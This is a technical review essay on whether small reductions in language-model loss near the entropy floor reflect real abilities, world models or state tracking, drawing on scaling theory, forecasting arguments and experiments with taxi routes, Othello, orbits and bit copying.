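| Exponent in trained networks (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Context needed to halve the remaining entropy | 8 times | 14 times |
| Training data needed to halve the excess loss | about 40 times | about 140 times |

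The agreement is good for a theory with no adjustable constants in its exponent, although the uncertainty in the WikiText prediction, 0.025, is large. Curves of loss against data for different context lengths also nearly coincided when Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled them with the same two exponents.

The fifth row follows from $r^{-0.265} = 1/2$, which gives $r = 2^{1/0.265}$, or about 14. If a model already makes full use of 1,000 tokens of WikiText, it would need about 14,000 tokens to halve the loss that further context could still remove, and about 190,000 to halve it again. Each step also requires much more training data, because tokens farther apart are more weakly connected.

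As with the Pythia models, these exponents may overstate how much data is needed, because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the loss without subtracting an entropy floor. With the Chinchilla formula's exponent for data, halving that part of the excess takes only about seven times as much data. But Lufkin and colleagues used differences in loss, which do not depend on the floor, and some of their exponents for much longer contexts were about as low as the one for WikiText.

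The tests cover only short contexts. The largest training sets made a few tens of tokens usable, or a few sentences, and the WikiText value of $\gamma$ comes from the first three context lengths. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for networks that train on trillions of tokens. Their assumption that models quickly learn to use nearby text is also uncertain. They checked it with contexts of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories, which has a simple vocabulary and few facts to recall. Oh and colleagues found that larger models predict rare words better than smaller ones even with nine tokens of context, which suggests that models of ordinary text may still have much to learn about nearby words.

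The theory also measures connections between pairs of tokens, which can miss a dependence on many tokens at once. Chen and colleagues showed this using two families of artificial sequences. In both, the connection between two points weakens with distance in the same way, but the information shared by long blocks grows as a power of their length in one family and only as a logarithm in the other.

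Tracking an object can create the same problem. Suppose that Ruth starts with the umbrella and that, in each of the next eight chapters, it changes hands between her and Tom with a probability of one half. Who has it in chapter nine depends on whether the number of exchanges was odd or even. Knowing whether it changed hands in just one chapter leaves the odds at 50 to 50, while knowing this for all eight determines who has it. Pair counts would never reveal this dependence, however much text a researcher analyzed, but a network that learned to update the owner after each exchange could use it. Real stories are seldom this symmetrical, and a recent mention of Tom with the umbrella would usually be a strong clue. But the example has the same structure as the sources that Sharan and colleagues used to prove that learning can be hard, so pair statistics are a poor guide to how much data a model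 needs to learn to track state.

### Context is not the same as state

Both theories describe how much text a predictor must see, not what it does with that text. A model can use distant text just to copy names, and it may need only the last twenty tokens to keep track of Ruth's umbrella. The best short-memory predictor in the theorem could be a huge table, but a network too small to store that table might make the same predictions by working out the state from the tokens in its window. So we can't tell whether a predictor has a world model just from how much earlier text it uses.

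We can't tell from the growth of shared information what kind of processing helps a predictor use long contexts. Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, showed that shared information grows as a power law if texts repeatedly refer to an endlessly complicated object and mention some parts of it much more often than others. A world full of facts is such an object, and perhaps a large vocabulary is too. In either case, a predictor could do better by remembering what the text has already mentioned, even if it had no rules for how events change the facts.

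In an experiment that comes closer to the question, Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier text into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled all of them except the chunk next to the passage being predicted. The models could still copy all the names and nearly all the phrases, and the topic and the author's style were the same. Even so, the models got less information from the earlier text, especially when the chunks were smallest. Order therefore matters, as it would for a model that follows events, since "Tom returned the umbrella" means something different before the loan than after it. But text shuffled this way is unlike anything in the models' training data, so part of the drop may come from models handling strange text badly.

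## Whether a small loss gap can still require new skills

A model that fails to track who has the umbrella in a story predicts badly on so few tokens that its average loss hardly changes. But people use language models to write whole reports and programs, where small disadvantages add up and one mistake can ruin the result. A small gap in average loss could therefore correspond to a large difference in ability.

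### Evidence that grows with length

Suppose a judge reads a text token by token to decide whether a person or a model wrote it, and knows the probability that each would give to every token. Each token multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. If a person wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds in the person's favor grows on average by the model's excess loss, $\varepsilon$, with each token. Starting from even odds, the judge reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about

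$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{4.6}{\varepsilon} \text{ tokens}$$

| Gap per token (nats) | Tokens needed for 100-to-1 odds |
|---|---|
| 0.08, the estimated excess of the best public model | 58 |
| 0.01 | 460 |
| 0.00007, from losing track of which characters are dead | about 67,000 |

The last figure is the length of a short novel, so even this gap would eventually give the model away.

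A model's loss on human text does not measure how quickly a judge gathers evidence from text the model wrote, so errors that barely affect the loss can be conspicuous when the model writes. Suppose that people get a token that decides whether a character is alive right 99 percent of the time, and the model gets it right half the time. The judge gains 0.64 nats on average from each such token in human text but 1.6 nats in the model's own text, because people almost never write that a dead character is alive.

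### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, turned this arithmetic into a way of forecasting AI, which they called the Direct Approach. They assume that indistinguishability implies competence. If experts cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of scientists, the model must be at least as good at producing such papers. The method has four steps:

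1. Choose a length $K$ over which the model's text should pass as human, such as the length of a scientific paper.
2. Estimate how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. This is the slowdown factor, $s$.
3. Calculate the excess loss at which a human judge would need $K$ tokens to reach a chosen confidence $\gamma$.
4. Use a scaling law to find how much computation it takes to reach that excess.

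Leaving out a small correction for wrong verdicts, the third step is

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{s}{K}\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Epoch AI, the research group where both researchers worked, estimates that a typical paper is 5,600 tokens long and that the median slowdown is 53. For 90 percent confidence, the excess loss must then be about 0.02 nats per token, a quarter of the estimated excess of the best public model. If each halving of the excess takes fifty times the computation, reaching that level would take roughly 2,000 times as much computation as that model used.

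Epoch AI combined the method with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast the arrival of AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The median date was 2029, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084. It took the values for $K$ and $s$ largely from polls of its staff and called them highly speculative. It also presented the dates as an extrapolation of trends, not as its authors' overall view.

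The forecast depends on the entropy floor, since a judge's evidence grows with the excess loss above that floor, not the total loss. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models and fitted the Chinchilla formula to different subsets of them. The fitted floor was 0.17 nats per token when they used only runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, and 1.45 when they used all the runs. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token would have an excess of 1.83 with the first floor and 0.55 with the second.

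The slowdown factor is also a problem because judges might misread evidence as well as respond to it slowly, as Sempere (2023) argued in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Sempere also pointed out that a model could be nearly indistinguishable from people most of the time but occasionally do something that gives it away at once. With an excess of 0.02 nats per token, a paper of 5,600 tokens contains about 117 nats of evidence that a model wrote it. An even guess between two names adds 0.69 nats of loss, so the model could make about 170 such guesses and stay within that total. A reader would surely notice that many confused names. An average loss therefore cannot guarantee that a model's text will pass as human, because passing depends on which errors make up the loss.

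Barnett and Besiroglu treat their result as an upper bound, since a program can play excellent Go without playing like a person. Their method is limited as evidence about the last nats, because a judge could recognize a model by its punctuation or its poor recall of obscure names, and closing those gaps would require no understanding of the situation. Evidence from such differences adds up over a long text just as evidence of missing understanding would.

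### Errors that compound

A stronger argument that small gaps matter comes from tasks in which every step has to succeed. In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, janus considered a 100-token task in which one unacceptable token means failure. A model that produces an acceptable token 90 percent of the time almost never completes the task, while a model at 99 percent completes it more than a third of the time. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* makes the same calculation for 1,000 tokens and compares the task to chip manufacturing, where a tiny failure rate at each of many steps can ruin most of the output.

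| Chance that a token is acceptable | Success over 100 tokens | Success over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Raising the probability of the correct token from 90 to 99 percent on every token would lower the loss by $\ln(0.99/0.9)$, or 0.095 nats per token, which is more than the estimated excess loss of the best public model. But most tokens in a solution carry little risk of error. If only one token in 1,000 of ordinary text is a step that can go wrong, the same improvement on those tokens lowers the average loss by about 0.0001 nats, yet it can determine whether the model completes a task of 100 such steps.

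nostalgebraist had not considered this argument before and accepted it in part. Ordinary writing also consists of many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly as models grow. nostalgebraist gave two reasons. A token can be slightly odd without being fatal, and even small models are already very reliable at producing acceptable tokens. Compounding causes a sudden improvement only while a model's reliability passes through the range in which the product of all the steps rises from near zero to near one.

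The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot correct them. A reader's comment on the Interconnects post lists three reasons a model might get 1 percent of steps wrong: it makes random errors, it meets a variety of hard steps, or it lacks one ability that the task keeps requiring. Taking the best of several attempts would fix random errors but not a missing ability. The table is the same in all three cases, so a jump in the success rate doesn't show that a model has gained a new skill. janus made a similar point, saying that the answer depends on what counts as a new capability.

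### Skills and the texts that need them

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue more directly that a fall in excess loss brings new abilities. They explain that ten times as much training data barely lowers the loss but makes a model much more capable because most of the loss is the entropy floor. The excess above that floor falls by about half when parameters and data both grow tenfold, and they argue that it includes the model's misunderstandings.

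Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person asked who feared violence has no doubt that it was the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of one half therefore has a loss of 0.69 nats on the answer, all of it excess.

The theory represents language as a network that links texts to the skills needed to understand them. A skill might be working out what a pronoun refers to or knowing that demonstrations can turn violent. Each text is between a paragraph and a few pages long and requires $k$ skills, chosen at random from the full set. Multiple-choice questions about the text test whether a model understands it. A model's competence at a skill is the share of texts involving that skill on which it answers correctly.

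Arora and Goyal then assume that a model's average loss on these questions is within a factor of about 1.1 of its excess loss on ordinary next-token prediction. They call this the cloze sufficiency assumption, after a kind of fill-in-the-blank test. Under this assumption, a model with a lower excess loss fails on a smaller share of texts, $\theta$.

Nobody knows which texts the model fails on, and the failures might all involve the same skills. But a text that needs one skill also needs $k-1$ others at random, which limits how far the failures can cluster. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of skills have no more than a share $\beta\theta$ of their texts among the failures, provided that

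$$H(\theta) < k\,\theta\;\mathrm{KL}(\beta\alpha \,\|\, \alpha)$$

$H(\theta)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$, and the divergence is between coins that land heads with probabilities $\beta\alpha$ and $\alpha$. If each text needs eight skills and the model fails on 5 percent of texts, at least 80 percent of skills have a failure rate of 16 percent or less. Without the assumption of random mixing, simple averaging would guarantee only a failure rate of 25 percent or less for the same share of skills.

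The theorem extends to combinations of skills by joining several texts into one and treating each group of skills as a single skill. Joining two texts doubles the chance that the combined text contains a failure, so the guarantee for pairs of skills is the same as the guarantee for single skills in a model that fails twice as often. The table gives the highest failure rate that the theorem allows for the best 80 percent of combinations, again with eight skills per text.

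| Skills combined | Model fails on 5% of texts | Model fails on 2.5% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 9% |
| 2 | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 56% | 31% |

On this theory, halving the excess loss makes a model as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills, and as good at groups of four as it was at pairs. The improvement depends on the ratio of the new gap to the old one, not on the gap's size in nats, so going from 0.08 to 0.04 nats above the floor would add as much as going from 0.8 to 0.4.

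The theory also offers an answer to the objection that models only memorize. Suppose there are 10,000 skills and a model trained on 10 billion tokens does well on each. After three tenfold increases in data, it should do well on most combinations of eight skills. There are $10^{32}$ such combinations, and the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so the model must have learned to combine skills in ways that don't appear there.

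### If the questions miss the excess

This argument depends on the cloze sufficiency assumption. Arora and Goyal support it by proving that suitable questions exist. At any position in a text, they divide the vocabulary into two lists, the words that people consider likelier than the model does and all the others, and ask which list contains the next word. If the model's excess loss at that position is $\varepsilon$, it answers wrongly with probability at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. They concede that these questions are fairly artificial. Such a question tests word choice, and a model might do badly on it because it does not know an obscure name.

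Most evidence suggests that larger models gain a great deal from rare words and facts. If a model halves its excess loss by memorizing names, its loss on questions about who feared violence need not change. The theorem about skill combinations would still be true, but the fall in loss would no longer imply fewer failures on the texts. If each obscure name counted as a skill, the theory would predict more knowledge but not necessarily better inference.

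Arora and Goyal's assumption also fixes how much of a model's excess loss shows up on the comprehension questions, and nothing in the theory justifies that amount. An excess of 0.08 nats per token adds up to 40 nats over a 500-token page. The assumption puts the loss on the questions at about 0.08 nats, so nearly all of the 40 nats have no effect on comprehension. If a larger part of them came from misunderstandings, the model would fail on almost every page.

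Other researchers have kept the assumption. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses it to derive a lower bound on excess loss, and *Skill Neologisms* (2026) builds on the same network of skills. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing the prediction about combinations, with 300 tasks that each chain together 2 to 10 steps using different skills. Every leading model tested was 4 to 10 percent less accurate at a skill within these tasks than when it used the skill alone. This modest drop is consistent with competence at combinations closely following competence at single skills. But it could also occur if models are less reliable in longer tasks, and the test did not relate the drop to loss.

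### How well loss predicts test scores

Researchers can compare models' losses with their test scores without relying on the theory. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* for 31 public models from nine general-purpose families and several specialized in code or mathematics. They measured loss in bits per character on recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, which the models were less likely to have trained on, and gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context. The average score on 12 tests rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell, with a correlation of −0.93. A model's average score was typically 3.1 percentage points from the line.

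The relation was much weaker when the text did not match the test, as with loss on web pages and scores in mathematics. The fit for mathematics excludes three Qwen models because they had apparently trained on some of the test questions.

Several later studies found a close relation between loss and test scores but disagreed about its shape. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found a logarithmic curve for code. In Sardana and colleagues' experiments, each reduction in loss raised the average test score by more than the previous one. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and speculated that most abilities rise steadily as loss falls. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reported that models of different sizes, trained with different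 methods of stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve of test performance against loss.

Loss tracks ability most closely when models train on the same text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even if they differ in size, design and vocabulary. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it. They also note that performance on individual tests can be much less regular, and that in one earlier study only 39 percent of tasks improved reliably with scale.

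These correlations are good evidence that lowering the loss improves a model, but they can't identify which part of the reduction caused the improvement. A larger model learns more facts, copies better and perhaps tracks situations better at the same time, so its scores would rise as its loss fell even if only one of these mattered for a given test. The measurements are also too coarse for the smallest gaps. Huang and colleagues found that the correlation stopped improving once they used about 3 million characters of text, or about 600,000 tokens, whereas detecting a gap of 0.00007 nats took about 200 million tokens in the earlier example.

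Developers often express a difference in loss as the amount of extra training computation that would produce it. If the excess falls as $C^{-a}$, two losses with excesses $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ correspond to a ratio in computation of

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2}\right)^{1/a}$$

In Barkeshli and colleagues' fit of the Chinchilla formula, $1/a$ is about 5.6. For a model with 100 billion parameters and an excess loss of 0.14 nats, lowering the loss by 0.01 nats is equivalent to using about 50 percent more computation, and lowering it by 0.00007 nats to using 0.3 percent more. The conversion shows that a small difference near the floor can correspond to a lot of computation, but it only measures the computation needed to reach a loss by ordinary scaling. A model that gained 0.00007 nats by learning to track deaths would have a different ability from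 one that gained it through 0.3 percent more training.

### Equal loss and different abilities

Two models can also have the same loss but different abilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text whose entropy floor they could calculate. They generated sentences from a random grammar and trained networks to fill in a missing word. Then they tested whether a simple classifier could read the grammar's hidden symbols from each network's internal activations.

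| Network | Loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that also tried to spoil the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of true probabilities had the lowest possible loss and did worst. A classifier can use only the table's predictions, while an ordinary network's activations contain more usable information about the grammar. So reaching the lowest possible loss does not guarantee that a model has learned a representation that transfers to other tasks.

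Other results in the same paper support Gwern's view. Networks kept improving on the tasks after their loss had stopped falling, and larger networks did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noise in training, which pushes a network toward solutions whose loss changes little when its parameters change slightly. For a simple language of matching brackets, they proved that the solution of this kind counts the brackets instead of memorizing sentences. Ordinary training may therefore tend to find the more general method even when the loss doesn't require it. But the languages were small and artificial, and the networks were given the words on both sides of the missing word, while a model such as GPT is given only the words before it.

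Models with equal loss differ more in ability when developers change the data or alter a finished model. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025), two versions of a model learned a new language, one with some English text mixed in. Their losses on the new language were similar, but the version without English became much worse at multiple-choice tests. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that loss correlated poorly with the ability to use long contexts across several variations in network design.

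The clearest cases come from compressing finished models, which saves memory by simplifying their parameters. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared compression methods and found that GPTQ left a model with a lower loss than AWQ did, but worse at answering numerical questions. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), one compressed model lost 43.6 percent of its definitions of rare words, twelve times the share that another lost with the same change in loss. These cases involve damage to an existing model, though, and training on more text may improve a model's abilities more evenly.

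### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Current models provide the most impressive evidence of reasoning, but their developers pretrain them on text and then train them further with reinforcement learning. Only pretraining lowers the loss in the sense used here, so we can't credit a finished model's proofs to the last nats alone.

Researchers also can't fix this by measuring the finished model's loss. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no training after pretraining, because later training adapts a model to conversations and it no longer predicts arbitrary text well. A finished model could reason better than its base model and still have a higher loss on ordinary web pages.

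Some comparisons partly separate the effects of different training stages. Wang, Dravid and colleagues' experiment with the opening "Okay" showed that Olmo could reason well without any reinforcement learning, but only after it had trained on examples that other models wrote. Tang and colleagues gave all their models the same final reinforcement learning, but before that they varied the kind and order of the text, not how far the loss had fallen. Huang and colleagues mention early evidence that the loss of base models also predicts mathematical ability after further training, but that evidence covers only the LLaMA family.

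A cleaner experiment would train several base models on the same text to different losses, give each the same reinforcement learning, and compare their reasoning. It would also need a second set of models whose losses differed only because some had memorized more facts. If reasoning differed within the first set but not the second, the better reasoning would have come from something other than memorized facts.

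The two stages probably depend on each other. Reinforcement learning can reward only the successes that a model produces. If a solution needs 100 correct steps and the base model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it succeeds once in about 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent it succeeds more than once in three, which gives reinforcement learning plenty to reward. A reduction in loss too small to notice could therefore determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. This would make the last nats valuable even if most of the remaining improvement came from reinforcement learning. But the base model wouldn't need a world model for this, because memorized solutions to similar problems could also make each step more likely to be correct.

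## Low loss without a coherent model of the underlying state

Nobody has a record of the latent state behind ordinary text, so researchers can't check directly whether a model that predicts the text well also tracks that state. When they generate sequences from a street map, a board game or the laws of motion, they know the true state at every step and can test prediction and state tracking separately.

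### Valid moves without a board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, and the current state determines which tokens are valid and which state each one leads to. For a taxi in Manhattan, the state is the current intersection and the destination. The tokens are directions such as "north", and a direction is valid if a street leaves the intersection that way.

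In this setting, perfect prediction is enough for a model to recover the automaton, which Vafa and colleagues define as being able to produce every valid route and no invalid one. A route is valid if each of its steps is, so a model meets this standard if, in every state, it gives some probability to each valid token and none to the others. The standard concerns only behavior, so a huge table could meet it without any internal representation of the state.

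A model can predict valid next moves almost perfectly and may still have recovered nothing about the underlying state. One example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 still names a valid column in more than 99 percent of states.

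This model's errors also barely raise its loss. If the players choose at random among the columns that still have room, the first column fills up after roughly 6,700 of the 7,000 moves. Until then, 1/7 is the correct probability for every column. Over the whole game, the model's loss averages about 0.02 nats per move above the minimum of 1.92.

Automaton theory offers a better test. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two states that really differ have at least one continuation, a sequence of further tokens, that is valid from one and not from the other. It may take many tokens for the difference to appear, so checking one token at a time can miss it. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations:

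- **Compression.** Two different routes lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** Two routes lead to different states. The model should accept some continuations after only one of them, and these should be the right ones.

In these tests a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01.

### Directions without a map

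Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained transformers on three kinds of routes between them: shortest paths, shortest paths with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Besides their own tests, they used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the current intersection from the network's activations.

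| Measure | Shortest paths | With traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a valid turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, share of accepted differences that are real | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, share of real differences found | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The first row is rounded, since no model was perfect. The models gave a valid route between two new points 96 to 99 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Yet all three often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

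The compression score is strict because Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted even one mismatch as failure. If mismatches were spread evenly, a score of 0.50 would mean only about 2 percent of continuations differed, and a score of 0.10 about 7 percent. The random-walk model may therefore be much closer to the true map than its score suggests.

Its errors are not random, though. Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 routes from this model and drew the street map they implied, adding a false street only where a route could not otherwise be drawn. On the resulting map, some streets labeled northwest ran east, and others would have to pass over neighboring streets. A map drawn from correct routes, corrupted at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

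The weakness matters in practice when a driver has to leave the planned route. At each step, with some probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with the valid turn it had ranked lowest.

| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path model, valid routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random-walk model, valid routes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

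Shortest-path routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so a 1 percent chance of a detour at each step would affect roughly a third of them. The share of valid routes also fell by a third, which suggests that the shortest-path model almost never recovered from a detour. Its training data contained no taxis that had left the best route, so the model could reach very low loss on that data without any ability to recover.

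### What made models more coherent

The model Vafa and colleagues selected for the imitated-traffic data did slightly worse on compression than the one for plain shortest paths, even though it had 14 times as many training tokens and 1.5 billion parameters instead of 89 million. The random-walk training set was larger still, but it also included situations a sensible driver would avoid.

The same effect appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two models from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), both transformers that predict moves from records of games. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and kept making valid moves after detours that led the other to make invalid ones. Expert games cover a narrow range of positions, so a model can predict their moves without representing the board correctly in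 every position.

Longer training helped too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. Compression rose from 0.50 to 0.65, and the share of valid routes with random detours at three-quarters of the steps rose from 74 to 85 percent. Some of the gain may have another cause, because the two teams used different implementations. The share of valid next turns was already 100 percent after one pass, so it could not have shown any improvement.

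Teoh and colleagues argue that ordinary training doesn't push a transformer to summarize the past, because attention lets it look up any earlier token. They added a second objective, which trains the network to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if a network meets both objectives perfectly, its internal state contains everything in the past that matters for the future. In practice, the second objective raised compression to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under detours to 95 percent.

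The results were less clear on web text. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the extra objective raised the loss by about 0.03 nats per token, while average accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose from 58.8 to 59.2 percent. One version lowered the loss by 0.13 nats on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage, but training a model to predict tokens further ahead achieved most of the same gain. So an objective that improves state tracking can raise average loss.

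In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) describe a case in which a model can minimize its training loss without learning the rule behind the data. They built worlds of 1,024 states, including one where the action "right" always undoes the action "left". They trained models to predict the next state on 95 percent of that world's transitions. The rest could be inferred from these, since a step left from 2 to 1 implies a step right from 1 to 2. The models learned every transition they saw but did no better than chance on the rest, regardless of model size or training length. A table of the roughly 1,950 training transitions predicts them as well as the rule does.

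Hiding the intermediate states changed this. A model that had to predict where two actions in a row would lead got at least 93 percent of the unseen transitions right. It learned all the seen transitions within 1,200 training steps but needed 16,000 to get half of the unseen ones right. Transitions that took two rounds of inference were harder. A transformer trained on two-action sequences got 49 percent of those right, while one trained on four-action sequences got 95 percent.

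Detkov and Thomson repeated the comparison with language models fine-tuned on family relations and similar facts about 512 renamed people. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" were about 1 percent accurate on facts they could have inferred. Leaving out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", raised accuracy to 45 percent for relations that undo each other and 73 percent for grandparents. Neither wording taught the models to infer a child from a parent when a parent could have several children.

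A model can thus learn separate facts from text that states every step, but working out the missing step helps it predict text that skips one, such as "Only one of them got wet: Ruth". Even then the examples need variety. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), a one-layer transformer learned to recall facts in new sentence patterns only when the training data was diverse. A larger network helped with less diverse data, until the researchers made the task more complex.

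### Orbits and the law of gravity

A model may track a different state from the one researchers have in mind. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. The model's predictions of new orbits explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and velocities, which determine the next position.

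To test whether the model used this state, the researchers trained it further on a small amount of data about another quantity that depends on the state. A model that represents the state should learn such a task easily and predict new cases correctly. They gave it 1 percent of the true gravitational forces on the planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true state as input.

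Vafa and colleagues adapted models trained on Othello to predict the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but its set of legal next moves often matched that of the true board exactly. They concluded that the models tend to treat positions with the same legal next moves alike. Next-token loss roughly rewards this, although two such positions usually lead to different legal moves later.

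In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model failed partly because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and made each value a separate token, so the network had to learn that neighboring values are close together. After training, the best linear fit between the tokens' internal representations and the true coordinates explained only 86 percent of the variation. On a simpler test problem, Liu and colleagues found that more training data improved this fit and a larger vocabulary worsened it. To keep the fit equally good, the data had to grow slightly faster than the vocabulary.

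They then trained transformers on exact coordinates with some added noise. A model given 100 earlier positions represented the size and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but gravitational force less well. A model given only two positions represented force with a fit of 0.999, but the ellipse less well. The first model had the lower prediction error, because a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points.

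For a single planet around a fixed sun, an ellipse and a position on it describe the state as completely as Newton's description does. The long-context model therefore had a coherent model of the orbit, though one that doesn't easily extend to forces. Lower loss led to Kepler's description instead of Newton's. A test based only on forces, like the first experiment, can fail a model that tracks the orbit in another form.

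### A wrong copy with almost no loss

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for one task, a model's loss can approach zero while its answer stays wrong. The model reads a string of bits and a stop symbol, then has to repeat the string. The loss is averaged over the repeated bits, which gives the log-perplexity.

The paper assumes that the model is a transformer of the kind behind most current language models, with a common type of position encoding it calls compact, and that the model always outputs the likelier bit. It also assumes that there is some endless string of bits, such as all zeros, that the model copies correctly and with complete confidence no matter how much of it the model receives.

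The argument depends on an earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues. If two long inputs of the same length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, such a transformer gives nearly the same output probabilities for both. Now flip one bit in a string of $N$ zeros. The fraction of changed positions is $1/N$, so for large enough $N$ the model responds as if the string were still all zeros. It writes zeros and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss on the flipped string is

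$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(-\ln p_{\text{flipped}} - \sum_{\text{other bits}} \ln p_k\Big)$$

The loss on the other bits is almost zero. The loss on the flipped bit is large but bounded, because numerical safeguards keep every probability above some tiny value. If the model gives the correct bit a probability of one in a million, the loss on that bit is 13.8 nats, which averages to 0.014 nats per bit over 1,000 bits and 0.00014 over 100,000 bits.

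Veličković and colleagues add that the training signal from the flipped string also vanishes, because the loss averages the one wrong bit with $N-1$ others. The deeper obstacle is the architecture. If the model is completely confident about all-zero strings of every length, the theorem shows that it cannot copy every string with one flipped bit, whatever the training data. An ordinary program that moves along the string bit by bit can copy a string of any length.

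The proof applies in the limit of very long strings and doesn't establish how long they must be. In tests with a small transformer and with Google's Gemma 3 4B, the probability of correctly copying a string of zeros that ends in a one fell sharply as the strings got longer, while the loss on that string approached the loss on the all-zero string. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

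A second problem is that loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. If a model assigns probability $c$ to its preferred answer on yes-or-no questions and is right a share $a$ of the time, its average loss is $-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$. A model that is right 90 percent of the time but always assigns its answer 60 percent probability has a loss of 0.55 nats. A model that is right 85 percent of the time and assigns 85 percent has a loss of 0.42 nats, so choosing by loss would favor the less accurate model.

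Veličković and colleagues looked for such cases by training a model to decide whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, a task with the same structure as tracking an umbrella that passes between two owners. They trained on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a version of the model every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths seen in training, versions with lower loss answered more accurately (correlation −0.94). On 128-bit strings, accuracy tended to rise slightly with loss, and the most accurate version had one of the highest losses.

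### The tokens that should matter

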